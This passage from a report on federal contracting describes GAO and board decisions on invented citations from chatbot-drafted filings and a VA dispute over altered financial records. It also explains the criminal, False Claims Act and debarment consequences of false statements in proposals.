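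At least three more GAO decisions followed in 2026. *GAO Slams Contractor For Fake Citations In Protest* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that in January GAO admonished a company protesting a solicitation for surgical instrument repair. In June GAO could not find four decisions that the excluded janitorial firm had cited. In July JAAW withdrew citations to a nonexistent decision and an irrelevant case, and GAO warned the company about future filings. Smith Anderson's *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"* describes Blazy, another case missing from the 2025 count, which ended in a formal admonishment for nonexistent authorities and invented quotations from testimony.

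That brings the known total to at least 24 decisions and 17 warnings. There are still two sanctions, or three if Blazy's admonishment counts. Burr & Forman expected tribunals to become stricter in 2026, but these few cases don't show that yet.

In 19 of the 20 decisions from 2025, the company had no lawyer and used a chatbot to write about a subject it didn't know well. Two unrelated litigants cited the same nonexistent case, *Tucker v. United States*.

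But these cases concern litigation, not RFI answers or proposals, and they can't show how often companies include invented information in their bids. In a protest, opposing lawyers look up the citations. If nobody looks up the contract numbers in 500 RFI answers, the agency won't find any invented ones.

### The Veterans Affairs payment dispute

In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dealt with altered financial records in a dispute between the Department of Veterans Affairs and Venergy, whose construction management contract the department had ended. Venergy claimed about $4.23 million for delays, and the department demanded about $1.84 million for late completion. During the exchange of evidence, Venergy produced audited financial statements that the department's damages expert couldn't reconcile with earlier information.

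*Discovery fraud comes at a price* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that someone had covered parts of the statements with electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary. The board found the alterations intentional. If the department had missed them, it would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million. The board dismissed Venergy's $4.23 million claim as a sanction but left the rest of the dispute open.

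The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who liked Grok, an AI chatbot, had access to the executive's Adobe Acrobat account. The executive didn't know whether that person had altered the files, and Venergy hadn't asked. A person can draw white boxes over a page in Acrobat without AI.

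This case concerned payment under an existing contract, so it doesn't show that bidders are falsifying documents with AI. The department's expert caught the changes by comparing the documents with other records, a method that also works on a false test report or project history in a bid. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told the outlet that detection now depends on whistleblowers or on fraud "so obviously bad that a human can detect it."

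### Penalties for false statements

A firm can lose a competition over a false statement in its proposal if the agency relied on the statement and it mattered to the result. This can happen even after the firm has won, a risk the lawyer Zach Prince discussed in Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny of what a bidder* (2026).

The heavier penalties depend on what the firm knew. Under the main criminal statute on false statements, prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The statute can apply to RFI responses as well as proposals, although prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a reseller's exaggerated claim about crack detection.

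Under the civil False Claims Act, the government must show actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth or reckless disregard for it, but need not prove a specific intent to defraud. A firm that loses can owe three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. Liability normally requires a request for payment, but a lie in a proposal can make later invoices false if it helped the firm win the contract. The Justice Department made this argument against the contractor SNC, alleging that false certifications about conflicts of interest had induced the government to award it contracts. SNC settled, according to Gordon Rees' *August 2026 Government Contracts Legal Update and Podcast* (2026).

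For AI-assisted proposals, the outcome would probably depend on who checked the text.

| What happened | Criminal false statement | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer checked the draft but missed a misplaced decimal point | No | Probably not, because ordinary carelessness isn't enough |
| Nobody checked, the chatbot invented a past customer, and the firm won and sent invoices | Hard to prove | Quite possibly, as reckless disregard |
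| The owner knew the customer was invented, and the firm won and sent invoices | Yes, if material | Yes, if material |
| The owner knew, but the firm lost | Yes, if material | Generally no, because the firm never requested payment |

Courts haven't settled how reckless disregard applies to unchecked chatbot text. But GAO and the Armed Services board have publicly warned about invented citations, so it is getting harder for a contractor to argue that it didn't know chatbots make things up. A signed certification that an employee checked the facts would make that argument even harder.

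For smaller frauds, agencies can use the Administrative False Claims Act. The Civilian Board issued rules in January 2026 for hearing such cases from agencies without their own administrative law judges, according to Fox Rothschild's *The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Issues New Rules of Procedure* (2026). The Act can also penalize a false written statement in a bid if the bidder expressly certified that it was true, even if the bidder was never paid. A "no AI" statement might qualify if the agency could prove it was false and material.

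These consequences matter little to a reseller that sends a hundred bids, certifies little and loses them all, but the agency can still refer the firm to its suspension and debarment official. The official can bar the firm from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, without waiting for a conviction. This would require evidence of serious misconduct, such as the same invented contract number in a dozen of the firm's bids.
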